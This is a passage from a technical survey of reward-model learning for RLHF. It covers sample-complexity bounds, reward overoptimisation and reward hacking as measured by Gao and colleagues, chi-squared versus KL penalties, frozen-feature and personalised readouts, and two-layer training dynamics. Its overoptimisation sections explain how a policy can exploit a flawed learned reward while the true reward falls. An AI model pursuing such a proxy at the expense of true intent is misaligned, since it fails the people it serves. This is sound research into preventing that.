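The rule is hard to apply in practice. It uses D̄ in place of D because D depends on the fitted reward, which the developer does not have when choosing the temperature. But Higuchi and colleagues treat D̄ as a given property of the problem and do not estimate it from data, and the constants hidden in ≲ are also unknown.

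### How much the bounds can tell a developer

Taken literally, the bounds require impractically many samples. If all hidden constants and D are 1, and M_R is 6, its smallest possible value in the running example, then reducing the label-weighted sampling term to 0.1 at β₂ = 0.1 with δ = 0.01 would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ samples. The theorems give upper bounds, and Higuchi and colleagues report no experiments that would show how loose they are.

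Part of the looseness comes from bounding the variation of r* by 2M_R, which is at least 12, although the standard deviation of r* under the ideal policy is about β₂/√2. If the reward errors are small compared with β₂ wherever the policies π_t put probability, the covariance is at most about β₂/√2 times the standard deviation of the error. The β₂ then cancels the leading factor 1/β₂, and the sampling term grows only like β₂^(−3/8). Halving the temperature then requires 2.8 times as many samples instead of 45 times as many, and it reduces the effective sample size of label weights by the same factor of 2.8. The appendix to Higuchi and colleagues' paper has a more general inequality that allows this kind of refinement under a stricter coverage condition.

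The figure of 45 can also be too low, because the calculation holds D fixed. As the temperature falls, the learned policy may concentrate on inputs that the weighted samples hardly cover. Coverage determines whether a developer faces a factor of 3 or something far worse, and the theorems do not predict it.

The analysis also assumes that the policy is the exact tilted policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Some developers periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. Tilting k times at temperature β multiplies k exponential factors together, so the exact optimum is the same as after one tilt at β/k. In the paper's experiments, resetting and tilting once at β/k behave similarly under the learned reward, but resetting gives significantly higher true reward. The formula for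 the optimum cannot explain this difference, so the optimiser's path must matter.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, object to the same assumption and analyse policy training directly. With n prompts and T steps of gradient ascent, their bound on the loss in the KL-regularised objective is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the true rewards are available and linear in fixed, known features, so their result does not cover learning the features or fitting the output layer.

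### Overoptimisation in experiments

Researchers speak of reward overoptimisation when optimising a learned reward further lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a fixed "gold" reward model supply the labels in place of people, so that they could score every policy by the gold reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve they fitted is

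R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence from the initial policy, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. By this formula, the gain is back to zero when the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold reward.

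The bounds of Higuchi and colleagues have a compatible shape. As β₂ falls towards the target temperature, Γ shrinks and the learning terms grow, so their sum has a minimum. But a rising upper bound does not prove that the true reward falls. With the bad set, the true reward does fall, and suddenly, as the set's share of the policy rises from about 6% at a temperature of 0.25 to about 95% at 0.15.

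Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the learned reward without measurably improving the gold reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a flawed reward but does not repair the reward itself.

How far the policy can safely move should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study this with pairwise comparisons. Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget K, the gain over the reference policy is at most

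s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2ρM)}),

where ρ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget well above log(ρM) therefore brings no further gain. If ρ is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%.

In their experiment, the team trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then optimised each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, either by taking the best of N responses or by exponential tilting. Tilting a finite pool needs no reinforcement learning, so this part of the experiment comes close to the exact policies in the theory of Higuchi and colleagues. The highest gold reward that each model reached grew like √(log M), and this curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels. For the smallest model,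 the data could not distinguish √(log M) from log M. The fit also supports the theory less directly than it seems to, because all the test responses belonged to new prompts, and in the theory responses outside the training comparisons bring no gain.

In the running example, the KL divergence can also grow logarithmically under the admissible-temperature rule. The ideal policy's divergence is about 1.9 + ½ log(1/β₂). At the lowest admissible temperature, which is proportional to T₂^(−2/11), it grows like (1/11) log T₂, far more slowly than the log M growth in Aouad and colleagues. The two settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but the small coefficient suggests that the rule is very conservative.

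### Penalising poor coverage directly

If the harm comes from inputs that the data barely cover, the penalty on the policy should reflect coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence does this too weakly. They measure coverage by

C(π) = average under π of π(x)/π_ref(x),

which up to constants is the chi-squared divergence. It is also the square of the integrand in D, with π in place of π_t and π_ref in place of ν. For the ideal policy at temperature 0.1, C is about 24. A policy that produces only the bad set has C = 1,000,000.

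The KL penalty uses the logarithm of such ratios, so even large differences between them change it little. At β = 0.1, the penalty for a policy on the bad set is 0.1 × log(10⁶) ≈ 1.4, which leaves a penalised learned reward of 6.6. The penalty for the ideal policy is 0.3, which leaves only 5.6, so the optimiser selects the policy on the bad set. A penalty of 0.1 × C would subtract 100,000 from that policy's learned reward.

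With the penalty β · C(π), the optimal ratio π/π_ref grows linearly in r̂/β instead of exponentially. In the example, setting β = 0.1 raises the bad set's probability to about 20 times its reference value, which is still only 2 in 100,000. The mean true reward is 5.6 at β = 0.1 and 5.9 at β = 0.01. The best KL-regularised policy reaches nearly 5.8, at a temperature of about 0.35, but the developer would have to find that temperature without seeing the true reward.

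Huang and colleagues build the idea into Direct Preference Optimization by replacing the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref in its loss with z + log z, which combines the two penalties. The method trains on n preference pairs under the Bradley-Terry model. For true rewards between 0 and R_max and a suitable penalty coefficient, they prove that it falls short of any comparison policy π by at most the order of

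V e^(2R_max) √(C(π) log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the range of the rewards that these policies imply. The bound contains only the coverage of the comparison policy, whereas D also involves that of the learned policy, which nobody knows in advance.

This guarantee covers pairwise labels, which the analysis of Higuchi and colleagues does not, but it doesn't analyse feature learning. It assumes that the candidate policies include the optimal regularised policy and that training reaches the global minimum of the loss. The factor e^(2R_max) is also large, about 160,000 at R_max = 6, and the required number of pairs grows with its square. Huang and colleagues describe this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. The best penalty coefficient also depends on the coverage and value of the policies, which are unknown. Using a default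 coefficient that doesn't depend on them replaces √C(π) in the bound with C(π), which is about five times larger for the ideal policy in the running example.

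## Starting from pretrained features and training only the output layer

A developer who starts from a pretrained language model instead of random directions may not need the feature-learning stage. Pretraining has already produced thousands of features from far more text than any set of preference pairs contains. If the true reward is close to a linear combination of these features, the developer only has to fit the output layer, which is a convex problem. The language model then has to process each response only once, because its features for that response don't change during training.

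### The guarantee for a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how much data this takes. They assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a*·φ(x), where φ(x) is a known vector of d features (so d now counts features). The developer fits a readout â by maximum likelihood on n comparisons, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss under a limit on the length of a. Write zᵢ for the feature difference between the two responses in pair i. With probability at least 1 − δ,

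(1/n) Σᵢ ((â − a*)·zᵢ)² ≲ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n).

The left side is the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on the training pairs, which equals the squared length of â − a* in the norm set by the covariance matrix of feature differences, G = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ. This error falls at the rate 1/n. The ridge bound of Higuchi and colleagues falls more slowly, at the rate 1/√T₂, but it also covers features that represent the reward only approximately.

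The number γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward that the limits permit. For a largest reward of 6, the factor 1/γ² is about 164,000. This factor covers the worst case, in which every pair is very lopsided. If the two responses in most pairs have similar rewards, classical large-sample theory gives a mean squared error of about 4d/n. With 2,048 features and 550,000 pairs, this is 0.015, so a typical reward difference is off by 0.12. An error of that size changes a predicted probability by about 3 percentage points at most.

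Fixed features also help with collecting data because the matrix G does not depend on the annotators' choices, so the developer can work out in advance which comparisons would be most informative. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about pairs whose feature difference z has the largest value of zᵀG⁻¹z, with a small multiple of the identity added to G if it is singular. When annotators rank K responses at once, the developer can split the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT model, or use the likelihood of the whole ranking. Both methods converge, but using the whole ranking gives a smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three features, this advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4.

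### Responses that the data barely cover

The bound controls the error only in directions that the comparisons cover. Take one prompt with three responses, each with its own feature, and true rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Annotators compare A with B n − 1 times and C with B once. With probability 0.27, C wins its only comparison, and its fitted reward then exceeds A's. The error on this pair hardly affects an average over n pairs, so the bound still holds. But a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward then picks C, whose true reward is 2 lower than A's. The policy's expected loss is therefore at least 0.54, however often annotators compare A with B.

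Zhu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an example with four responses, where the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their remedy is a pessimistic policy. Instead of trusting â, the developer considers all readouts that are compatible with the error bound and scores each policy by the worst of them. The score has an explicit formula:

â·(φ̄ − v) − f √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ G⁻¹ (φ̄ − v)).

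Here φ̄ is the average feature vector under the policy, f is the square root of the error bound, and v is a reference vector. If v is the feature vector of B in the example, the square root that multiplies f is about 1 for A and √n for C. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty on A goes to zero as n grows, but the penalty on C does not. As long as the true readout is among the compatible ones, the penalty on C stays large enough to bring C's score down to its true value or below.

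Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so without the reference vector, the formula could penalise a policy for uncertainty about a constant that all responses share.

The pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times f times the square root above, evaluated at the best policy. As in the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, only the coverage of good responses matters. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In simulations of the four-response example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the fitted readout converged in the norm of G. The plain policy still stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero.

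Li and colleagues object that analyses based on maximum likelihood need strong coverage conditions, which high-dimensional features rarely meet. This is a fair objection to claims that the fit recovers the whole output layer, but the pessimistic guarantee requires much weaker coverage. A greater concern is that both analyses assume a linear reward.

### When the reward is not linear in the features

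In the running example, suppose that pretraining has found the hidden direction exactly and that the frozen features are u and u², where u = θ·x. The true reward is 6u² − u⁴ − 3, so only u⁴ is missing. (The figures for this example are elementary calculations, not results from the papers.) For two independent inputs, the difference in true reward is

(u₁² − u₂²)(6 − u₁² − u₂²).

The input with the larger u² is therefore better whenever u₁² + u₂² is below 6, which is the case for 95% of pairs. Maximum likelihood gives u a coefficient of zero, by symmetry, and u² a coefficient of about 0.5. The fitted reward model therefore ranks 95% of pairs correctly, which would be excellent accuracy for a real reward model.

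The policy built from it is worse than doing nothing. Tilting the normal distribution by u²/2 at temperature β gives another normal distribution with a larger variance, and its mean true reward is about

−3/(β − 1)².

This is −0.33 at β = 4 and −3 at β = 2, compared with 0 for the reference policy. At β = 1 or below, the tilted distribution does not exist. More comparisons do not help, because these numbers already assume infinite data. Pessimism does not help either, because the set of readouts compatible with the data shrinks around a wrong one. If we restrict the responses to |u| ≤ 4, the plain and pessimistic policies both end up at u = ±4, where the true reward is −163. Adding the one missing feature, u⁴, would solve the problem.

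*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected loss of the fitted model is at most the loss of the best model in the chosen class plus terms that vanish as the data grow. With frozen features, the class consists of all output layers on those features, and more data cannot reduce the expected loss below that of the best one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gap between this minimum loss and the loss of the true reward is the misspecification error, which equals the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and those of the best model in the class.

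The size of the error depends entirely on the features. It is very large for features chosen without any knowledge of θ. At d = 1,000 input dimensions, 1,000 such features explain at most 0.0015% of the variance of the running-example reward, averaged over all possible hidden directions, and a million explain at most 0.6%. Pretrained features are not chosen this way, so we can infer little about them from these figures. But the figures do show that the advantage of skipping the first stage comes from pretraining and not from convexity.

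### Networks on top of an embedding

A developer can relax the linearity assumption without changing the language model by replacing the linear head with a small neural network. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) analyses this design and begins by explaining why the features are necessary. In a typical data set, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least about N log N comparisons. Only a function of shared features can use information about one response to score another, including a new one.

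Their theorem assumes that a known embedding maps each prompt and response to d numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is a smooth function of these numbers. If training comes close enough to the global minimum of the loss, the KL divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities (with very large log-ratios cut off) falls like

n^(−q/(q+d)),

up to logarithmic factors, where q combines the smoothness of the preference probabilities with a second regularity condition. Errors in the reward differences also vanish on most of the embedding space, though the bound is weaker for lopsided pairs.

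This rate is extremely slow because the embedding dimension d appears in the exponent. With q = 4, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons when d = 4, and 2⁵¹³ times as many when d = 2,048. The theorem proves that the method eventually converges, but it cannot explain good results on realistic data sets. The true rate is presumably better if embeddings of real text lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, but the theorem does not use such structure.

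The other assumption is that the reward is a function of the embedding. If it fails, no head can compensate, because every head gives the same reward to two responses with the same embedding. A smooth head also gives nearly the same reward to responses whose embeddings are nearly the same, which is a risk for the closely spaced reasoning pairs that Xie and colleagues measured. A flexible head may still separate them, but its output would have to change steeply over a short distance, which the smoothness condition makes harder.

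Sun and colleagues also argue for comparing responses to different prompts, which their theorem allows. Such responses tend to differ more in reward, so annotators label more of the pairs correctly. If the rewards of two responses are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a Bradley-Terry annotator picks the better response 67% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, this rises to 78%. The drawbacks are that one response is much better than the other in more of the pairs, and that people may find it odd to compare a poem with a tax answer.

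### Shared features and a readout for each person

So far there has been one true reward. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a single reward model has to disappoint nearly half of them. Barreto and colleagues instead give person h the reward

r_h(x) = w_h·φ(x),

with features φ that everyone shares and a readout w_h of their own. The training data record which rater made each choice. The developer first trains the features and the readouts of all raters together. For a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only w_h, by logistic regression on that person's comparisons. This second step is readout-only training, with features that come from preference data instead of from pretraining alone.

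Their theory asks how many raters the first step needs. Suppose that m raters each label n pairs, and rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. Let V₁ be the variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and V₂ the variance between raters' average losses. For a fixed model, the training loss then differs from the expected loss over the whole population by at most

(1/(3m)) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], with g = log(2/δ),

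with probability at least 1 − δ. More comparisons per rater reduce only V₁/n, so the bound levels off unless the number of raters grows. As an illustration, take V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With 10,000 raters who label one pair each, the bound is 0.006. With 100 raters who label 100 pairs each, it is 0.043, and infinitely many labels from the same 100 raters would only lower it to 0.042. A version for the fitted model adds the logarithm of a measure of the model class's size.

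In the main experiment, the team used the 60,829 training examples of UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses, and the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma 1.1. Each synthetic rater liked or disliked each of 13 computable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible raters. The team tested the model on 500 new raters. After ten comparisons from a new rater, a model with 32 shared features predicted about 70% of that rater's choices on test pairs. Accuracy improved with more raters, consistent with the bound, and 30 comparisons were enough to adapt well to a new rater.

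The most relevant baseline is an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled choices, with its last layer refitted to each new person. It did no better than the unadapted model, although the fitting problem was also convex. A plausible reason is that opposite tastes cancel in pooled data. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, the pooled choices show no overall preference about length, so they provide no training signal for sharpening a length feature. Models that adapted a nonlinear network to the ten comparisons also did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed at chance when given the comparisons in the prompt.

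Synthetic raters suit this method because their rewards are constructed to be linear in a few properties. The team therefore also used public reward models as raters, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. They held out one reward model at a time and adapted to it with 50 comparisons. The shared-feature model matched or beat both baselines in most cases. But this test used only examples on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority, and a reward model reflects the average preferences of many people, so it is still unclear how well the method works for individuals.

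### Readouts from principal components

Learning shared features in this way requires rater identities, which many data sets lack. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to learn without these identities. They run a frozen network over 550,000 preference pairs, subtract the internal vector of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, and apply principal component analysis to the differences. This produces orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the differences vary along them. They use the first 100 directions as ready-made readouts. For a new user, they weight each readout in proportion to e^(−loss), where the loss is the readout's Bradley-Terry loss on a handful of the user's comparisons.

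The "users" in the tests are benchmark categories, such as humour or scientific rigour. The team adapted to each category with 5 comparisons on the RPR benchmark, which tests preferences that depend on context, and with 15 on RewardBench. The table gives the share of test pairs ranked correctly. The team adapted the random readouts in the same way, and where it tried two kinds, the table shows the better one. The single readout is trained on all 550,000 pairs and does not adapt.

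| Frozen network | Benchmark | Single readout | Random readouts | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma reward model, 2B | RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma reward model, 2B | RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 reward model, 8B | RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3 reward model, 8B | RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 chat model, 9B | RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
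| Gemma 2 chat model, 9B | RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

For the smallest network, random readouts account for about 70% of the improvement. Much of that gain comes from using a few of the user's comparisons rather than from the choice of directions, since the single readout uses none of them. For the chat model on RPR, random readouts do much worse than the single readout, and the principal components are clearly better.

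The mathematical motivation for principal components is weak. Luo and colleagues set the gradient of a penalised Bradley-Terry objective to zero and derive an equation whose solutions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. They replace 1 − σ(t) with ½ + ct but leave c unspecified. Its value is −1/4, and a negative c would require a negative eigenvalue, which no covariance matrix has. They also assume that the differences average to zero, which removes the simplest signal of what annotators prefer. They do call the connection approximate. It is safer to read the components as the directions in which paired responses differ most, from which the user's comparisons then select the useful ones.

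### When a new readout is enough

A poor result for a new person can come from a bad readout or from bad features. The user-friendliness category of RPR is an example of the first. On the 2B reward model, the single trained readout ranks 50.6% of the category's pairs correctly, no better than chance, while one of the 100 components reaches 79.8% on the same frozen features. Picking the best of 100 readouts on the test data inflates this accuracy, but with more than 80 test pairs, luck alone would rarely take a useless readout much above 65%. The features therefore contained information that the single trained readout did not use.

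The hard chat questions on RewardBench look more like the second case. Adaptation raises the 2B model from 46.7% to 65.0%, still below the 68.4% that the 8B model reaches without adaptation. How the network was trained matters as well as its size. With principal components and the same number of comparisons, the 8B reward model beats the slightly larger chat model by 13.5 percentage points on RPR and by 5.5 on RewardBench. The two networks also differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with preference training improving the features themselves.

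The rewards of m raters span at most m dimensions, which limits what features learned from those raters can capture. Suppose that people's tastes depend on 13 independent Gaussian properties, each equally likely to be liked or disliked, and that the learned features contain only what the raters' rewards contain. With five raters, the features capture on average 5/13 of a new person's squared weights, and even a perfectly fitted output layer would predict only about 71% of that person's choices. With ten raters, the figure is about 84%. A property that no rater cared about would be missing from the features however many comparisons the new person supplied. Adding more features does not solve this, because with too many of them the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, and the features no longer carry over to new people.

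The second limit is the amount of data from the new person. Ten comparisons have only 1,024 possible outcomes, too few to distinguish 8,192 kinds of people, so some errors are unavoidable even with ideal features. To see which limit is causing errors, a developer can ask a few volunteers for several hundred comparisons, including some repeated ones. Sampling error in the output layer should be roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of comparisons. If accuracy levels off well below the rate at which a volunteer repeats their own choices, the likely cause is a missing feature or an output layer that is too simple. Training a small network on the same embedding can help to tell which. If its accuracy levels off at the same point, the developer has a reason to retrain the features.

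## Training both layers together

Joint training updates the feature directions and the output layer at every step. It is harder to analyse than two-stage training because each layer's updates change the optimisation problem for the other.

### How the layers affect each other

For a preference pair, let p = 1 − σ(r(x₊) − r(x₋)) be the probability that the model gives to the choice the annotator did not make. Leaving out the biases, one step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the direction of unit j to

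wⱼ + η aⱼ · average of p [s′(wⱼ·x₊) x₊ − s′(wⱼ·x₋) x₋]

and its coefficient to

aⱼ + η · average of p [s(wⱼ·x₊) − s(wⱼ·x₋)].

The averages run over the pairs in the batch, and the learning rate η absorbs the factor 1/N. The coefficient aⱼ multiplies the update to unit j's direction, so the direction changes quickly when aⱼ is large and not at all when it is zero. The direction in turn determines the feature values used to update the coefficient. All units also share the factor p, which depends on the whole network's output. In two-stage training, small frozen coefficients keep p close to one half, so each unit's direction changes almost independently of the others.

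The best readout also changes as the features improve. In the running example, the best readout for units that share a direction is proportional to m⁴, where m is their overlap. This factor is 0.06 at m = 0.5 and approaches 1 as the units align, so the best readout at m = 0.5 is sixteen times too small for aligned units.

A short calculation shows when the moving readout matters. (The formulas and figures for the running example in this section are elementary calculations and do not come from the papers.) Suppose that the training signal and the activation have a lowest common degree k, and ignore higher degrees. While the network's output is negligible, the overlap m and the coefficient a of a unit follow

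dm/dt = k q a m^(k−1) (1 − m²), da/dt = q mᵏ,

where the constant q depends on the link, the activation and the loss. The same equations hold for squared error and, on average, for comparisons. For small m they imply that k a² − m² stays constant.

If a unit's output coefficient a starts well above 1/√(kd) in size, it barely changes during the search, so joint training begins almost exactly like the first stage of two-stage training. The two methods can differ for units whose coefficient has the wrong sign. With a frozen readout, such a unit drifts away from θ for good. In joint training, its coefficient moves towards zero, and the unit turns towards θ if the coefficient changes sign before the overlap vanishes. This happens only if the coefficient starts below about 1/√(kd) in size, which is 0.022 for k = 2 and d = 1,000.

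### A complete proof for one target

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, follows joint training from a random start to a small loss. The inputs are vectors of d random signs, and the label is the XOR function y = −x₁x₂, which is 1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they agree. Neither coordinate alone is any help in predicting the label. Since

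−x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(x₁ + x₂)²,

a network needs units along two directions, one with positive coefficients and one with negative coefficients.

The network has ReLU units without biases, and ordinary minibatch SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss with the same learning rate. Each coefficient starts with an absolute value equal to the length of its weight vector. Glasgow proves that the expected loss goes to zero as d grows if the number of samples is about d times a power of log d. The neural tangent kernel, which describes networks whose features barely change during training, needs about d² samples for the same task.

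Glasgow calls the first phase signal-finding. The network's output is still small, so the derivative of the loss is close to −y for every input. For a unit with a positive coefficient, the part of w along (1, −1) in the first two coordinates grows exponentially, and the part along (1, 1) shrinks at the same rate. For a unit with a negative coefficient, the part along (1, 1) grows and the part along (1, −1) shrinks. The growth rate is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40 per unit of time, where time is the number of steps times the step size. At d = 1,000, the growing part starts at about 1/√d of the length of w, so it takes about 9 units of time to become as large as the rest.

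The hard part of analysing this phase is showing that the units do not disturb one another too much. A crude bound on the disturbance is of order |a| divided by a power of log d, which is larger than the useful gradient, of order |a|/√d. Glasgow therefore pairs each input with a copy whose first two coordinates have their signs flipped. Both inputs have the same label, so their contributions to the useful gradient cancel unless the flip switches the ReLU unit on or off. Most of the disturbance in these coordinates cancels in the same way, so the useful gradient outweighs what remains for a substantial fraction of the units. When the phase ends, each of the four sign combinations has at least a tenth of all units pointing mainly towards it.

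In the second phase, called signal-heavy, the useful parts of the weights dominate the output. Training the output layer now matters because a unit that has found a feature gets a larger coefficient, which makes its weights grow faster, which in turn increases the coefficient. Suppose a good unit has size 1 and a useless one has size 0.01. If both grow at the same relative rate, the good unit stays 100 times larger. If the coefficients were instead frozen at equal size, growth would be linear, and after both units had gained 10, their sizes would be 11 and 10.01. Glasgow remarks that the proof would then break down, because the useless units could come to contribute a substantial share of the output.

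Joint training separates useful units from useless ones because the useful units grow faster, whereas in two-stage training the ridge fit gives useless units little weight. The logistic loss also balances the four groups of inputs, since its gradient is largest for the group that the network classifies least confidently. This second phase takes only about log log d units of time.

The theorem requires Boolean inputs and fresh batches of at least about d samples. Glasgow expects the first phase to extend to Gaussian inputs but knows no direct way to extend the second. Regression would also be harder, because classification only requires a large output with the right sign, whereas a reward model must fit the whole curve.

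Suppose the true reward is −Rx₁x₂ and a Bradley-Terry annotator compares independent inputs. By the formula for h derived earlier, the average gradient at the start is Glasgow's gradient multiplied by ½ tanh(R). For R = 1 the factor is 0.38, so signal-finding would take about 2.6 times as many steps but would search for the same directions. Extending the rest of the argument to comparisons would still require a proof that covers the random fluctuations and the whole second phase.

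### Joint training near the solution

Another approach is to prove that joint training works once the network is close to the target. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, assume that the labels come from a small "teacher" network of ReLU units whose directions all lie in a subspace of dimension r. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is squared error with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of all weights. Before training, they subtract the constant and the linear trend from the labels.

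The algorithm begins with one large gradient step, in which the weight decay cancels the initial weights. This leaves unit j with weights approximately proportional to H wⱼ, where the matrix H is the sum of a* w* w*ᵀ over the teacher's units. H maps every vector into the teacher's subspace. With enough units, each teacher direction then has at least one unit within a small angle ε₀ of it.

The second stage freezes the directions and fits the output layer with a penalty on Σ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, which is a convex problem. The third stage trains both layers together and halves the weight decay after every round. Zhou and Ge prove that the loss falls below any chosen ε in time of order 1/(ηε²), where the step size η must shrink with ε. In the limit, each unit either aligns exactly with a teacher unit or disappears.

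Weight decay makes this possible because a² + ‖w‖² is at least 2|a|‖w‖, so it acts like a penalty on the total weight of the units. Two units 10 degrees to either side of a teacher direction need about 1.5% more total weight than a single aligned unit to produce the same linear part, so the penalty favours alignment. Repeatedly halving the penalty removes the bias it causes.

Training both layers together in the final stage requires fewer units than freezing the first layer. When the first layer is frozen, its random directions within the subspace must cover it finely enough for the readout to build the target, which takes (1/ε)^(O(r)) units for an error of ε. Joint training takes only (1/ε₀)^(O(r)) units, where ε₀ depends on the teacher and not on the desired accuracy. If the exponent were exactly r = 3, with ε₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, joint training would take a thousand units and freezing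 would take a billion. The reduction is far smaller for a single hidden direction.

Zhou and Ge use exact averages over the input distribution and do not calculate how many samples are needed, though they say a polynomial number would suffice. They also require H to have full rank on the subspace, a condition that fails for a target without a quadratic trend, such as the raw rewards of the running example.

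The convex second stage is included for the sake of the proof. Zhou and Ge describe proving that joint training converges between the early and final stages as an open problem. Glasgow's earlier proof covers the whole course of training, but only for XOR. More recent work on long training also leaves the general problem open. Montanari and Urbani follow both layers through the middle phase, but in a Gaussian approximation of the network, and Montanari and Wang analyse gradient descent with the output layer fixed.

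### How fast the readout should learn

A developer can also weaken the coupling between the two layers by giving them different learning rates. If the output layer learns much faster, it stays close to the best fit for the current features, so only the slower change in the features needs to be analysed. *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks* (2023), which Tsiolis and colleagues cite, uses this idea to prove convergence.

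This simplifies the mathematics but can slow the search for features. Take the running example with numerical labels and a single unit whose activation is g itself. The overlap then obeys

dm/dt = 96 a m³ (1 − m²).

With a frozen at 1 and d = 1,000, m takes about 5 units of time to rise from 0.03. A fast readout sets a to its best value, m⁴, which is about one in a million at the start, and the rise then takes about 1.7 million units. A tiny a is the best fit while the feature is uninformative, but it also shrinks the gradient that would improve the feature.

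Equal learning rates do not help a single unit, because its coefficient decays from 1 almost to zero in about 1/24 of a unit of time. In a network of N units, the decay takes N times as long because each unit supplies only a small part of the output. So the coefficients last longer than the search if N is well above d/8, or 125 units at d = 1,000. Two-stage training avoids the problem at any width by holding the output layer fixed until the features are learned.

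Training can also separate into time scales without any special choice of learning rates. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023) study the order in which a network learns the successive components of a target. In one part of the proof, the coefficients and overlaps start at powers of a small number ε. The loss on component l stays high for a time of order ε^(−(l−1)/(2l(l+1))) and then falls to zero exponentially fast. With finitely many units, the whole drop happens within a window of constant length. The proof also tracks units whose coefficient changes sign before they start to help, as in the calculation above.

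### When training goes on too long

The analyses above stop when the network has learned the target. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) study what happens if both layers keep training on the same noisy data. They use squared error and Gaussian inputs, and the target depends on one hidden direction through a link function with a linear trend. The number of samples is a fixed multiple of N·d, the number of first-layer weights. They find three regimes when the output-layer weights start small.

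The first regime lasts for a time that does not depend on N, and in it the network learns the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, and the sum of |aⱼ|/N over the units stays bounded. In the second regime, at times much longer than 1 but much shorter than N, the training error falls slowly, the test error stays roughly constant and the readout grows. Overfitting begins when the time reaches order N. The training error goes to zero, so the network reproduces the noise in every label. The sum of |aⱼ|/N grows to order √N, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method with fixed features. Montanari and Urbani call this last effect feature unlearning, because the network loses the low-dimensional structure it had found.

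Joint training therefore needs a stopping rule, but a wide network leaves plenty of time to apply it, since the interval between learning and overfitting grows in proportion to N. Overfitting is a smaller risk in two-stage training because the frozen directions cannot deteriorate and the ridge penalty directly limits the readout.

The results come from applying dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, to a model in which Gaussian random functions replace the network's prediction errors. Montanari and Urbani report that the model describes actual networks well, and they prove two simpler results that support it. The analysis does not cover the running example, because it assumes a linear trend, or preference data, because it assumes squared error.

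Overfitting to comparisons would probably do similar harm. When two responses differ in reward by 1, a Bradley-Terry annotator picks the worse one 27% of the time, so a model that reproduces every recorded choice ranks 27% of such pairs wrongly. Even where the ranking stays correct, long training can push the policy further from the reference than the developer intended, because the readout grows and doubling all rewards gives the same policy as halving the deployment temperature.

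### Features that appear late

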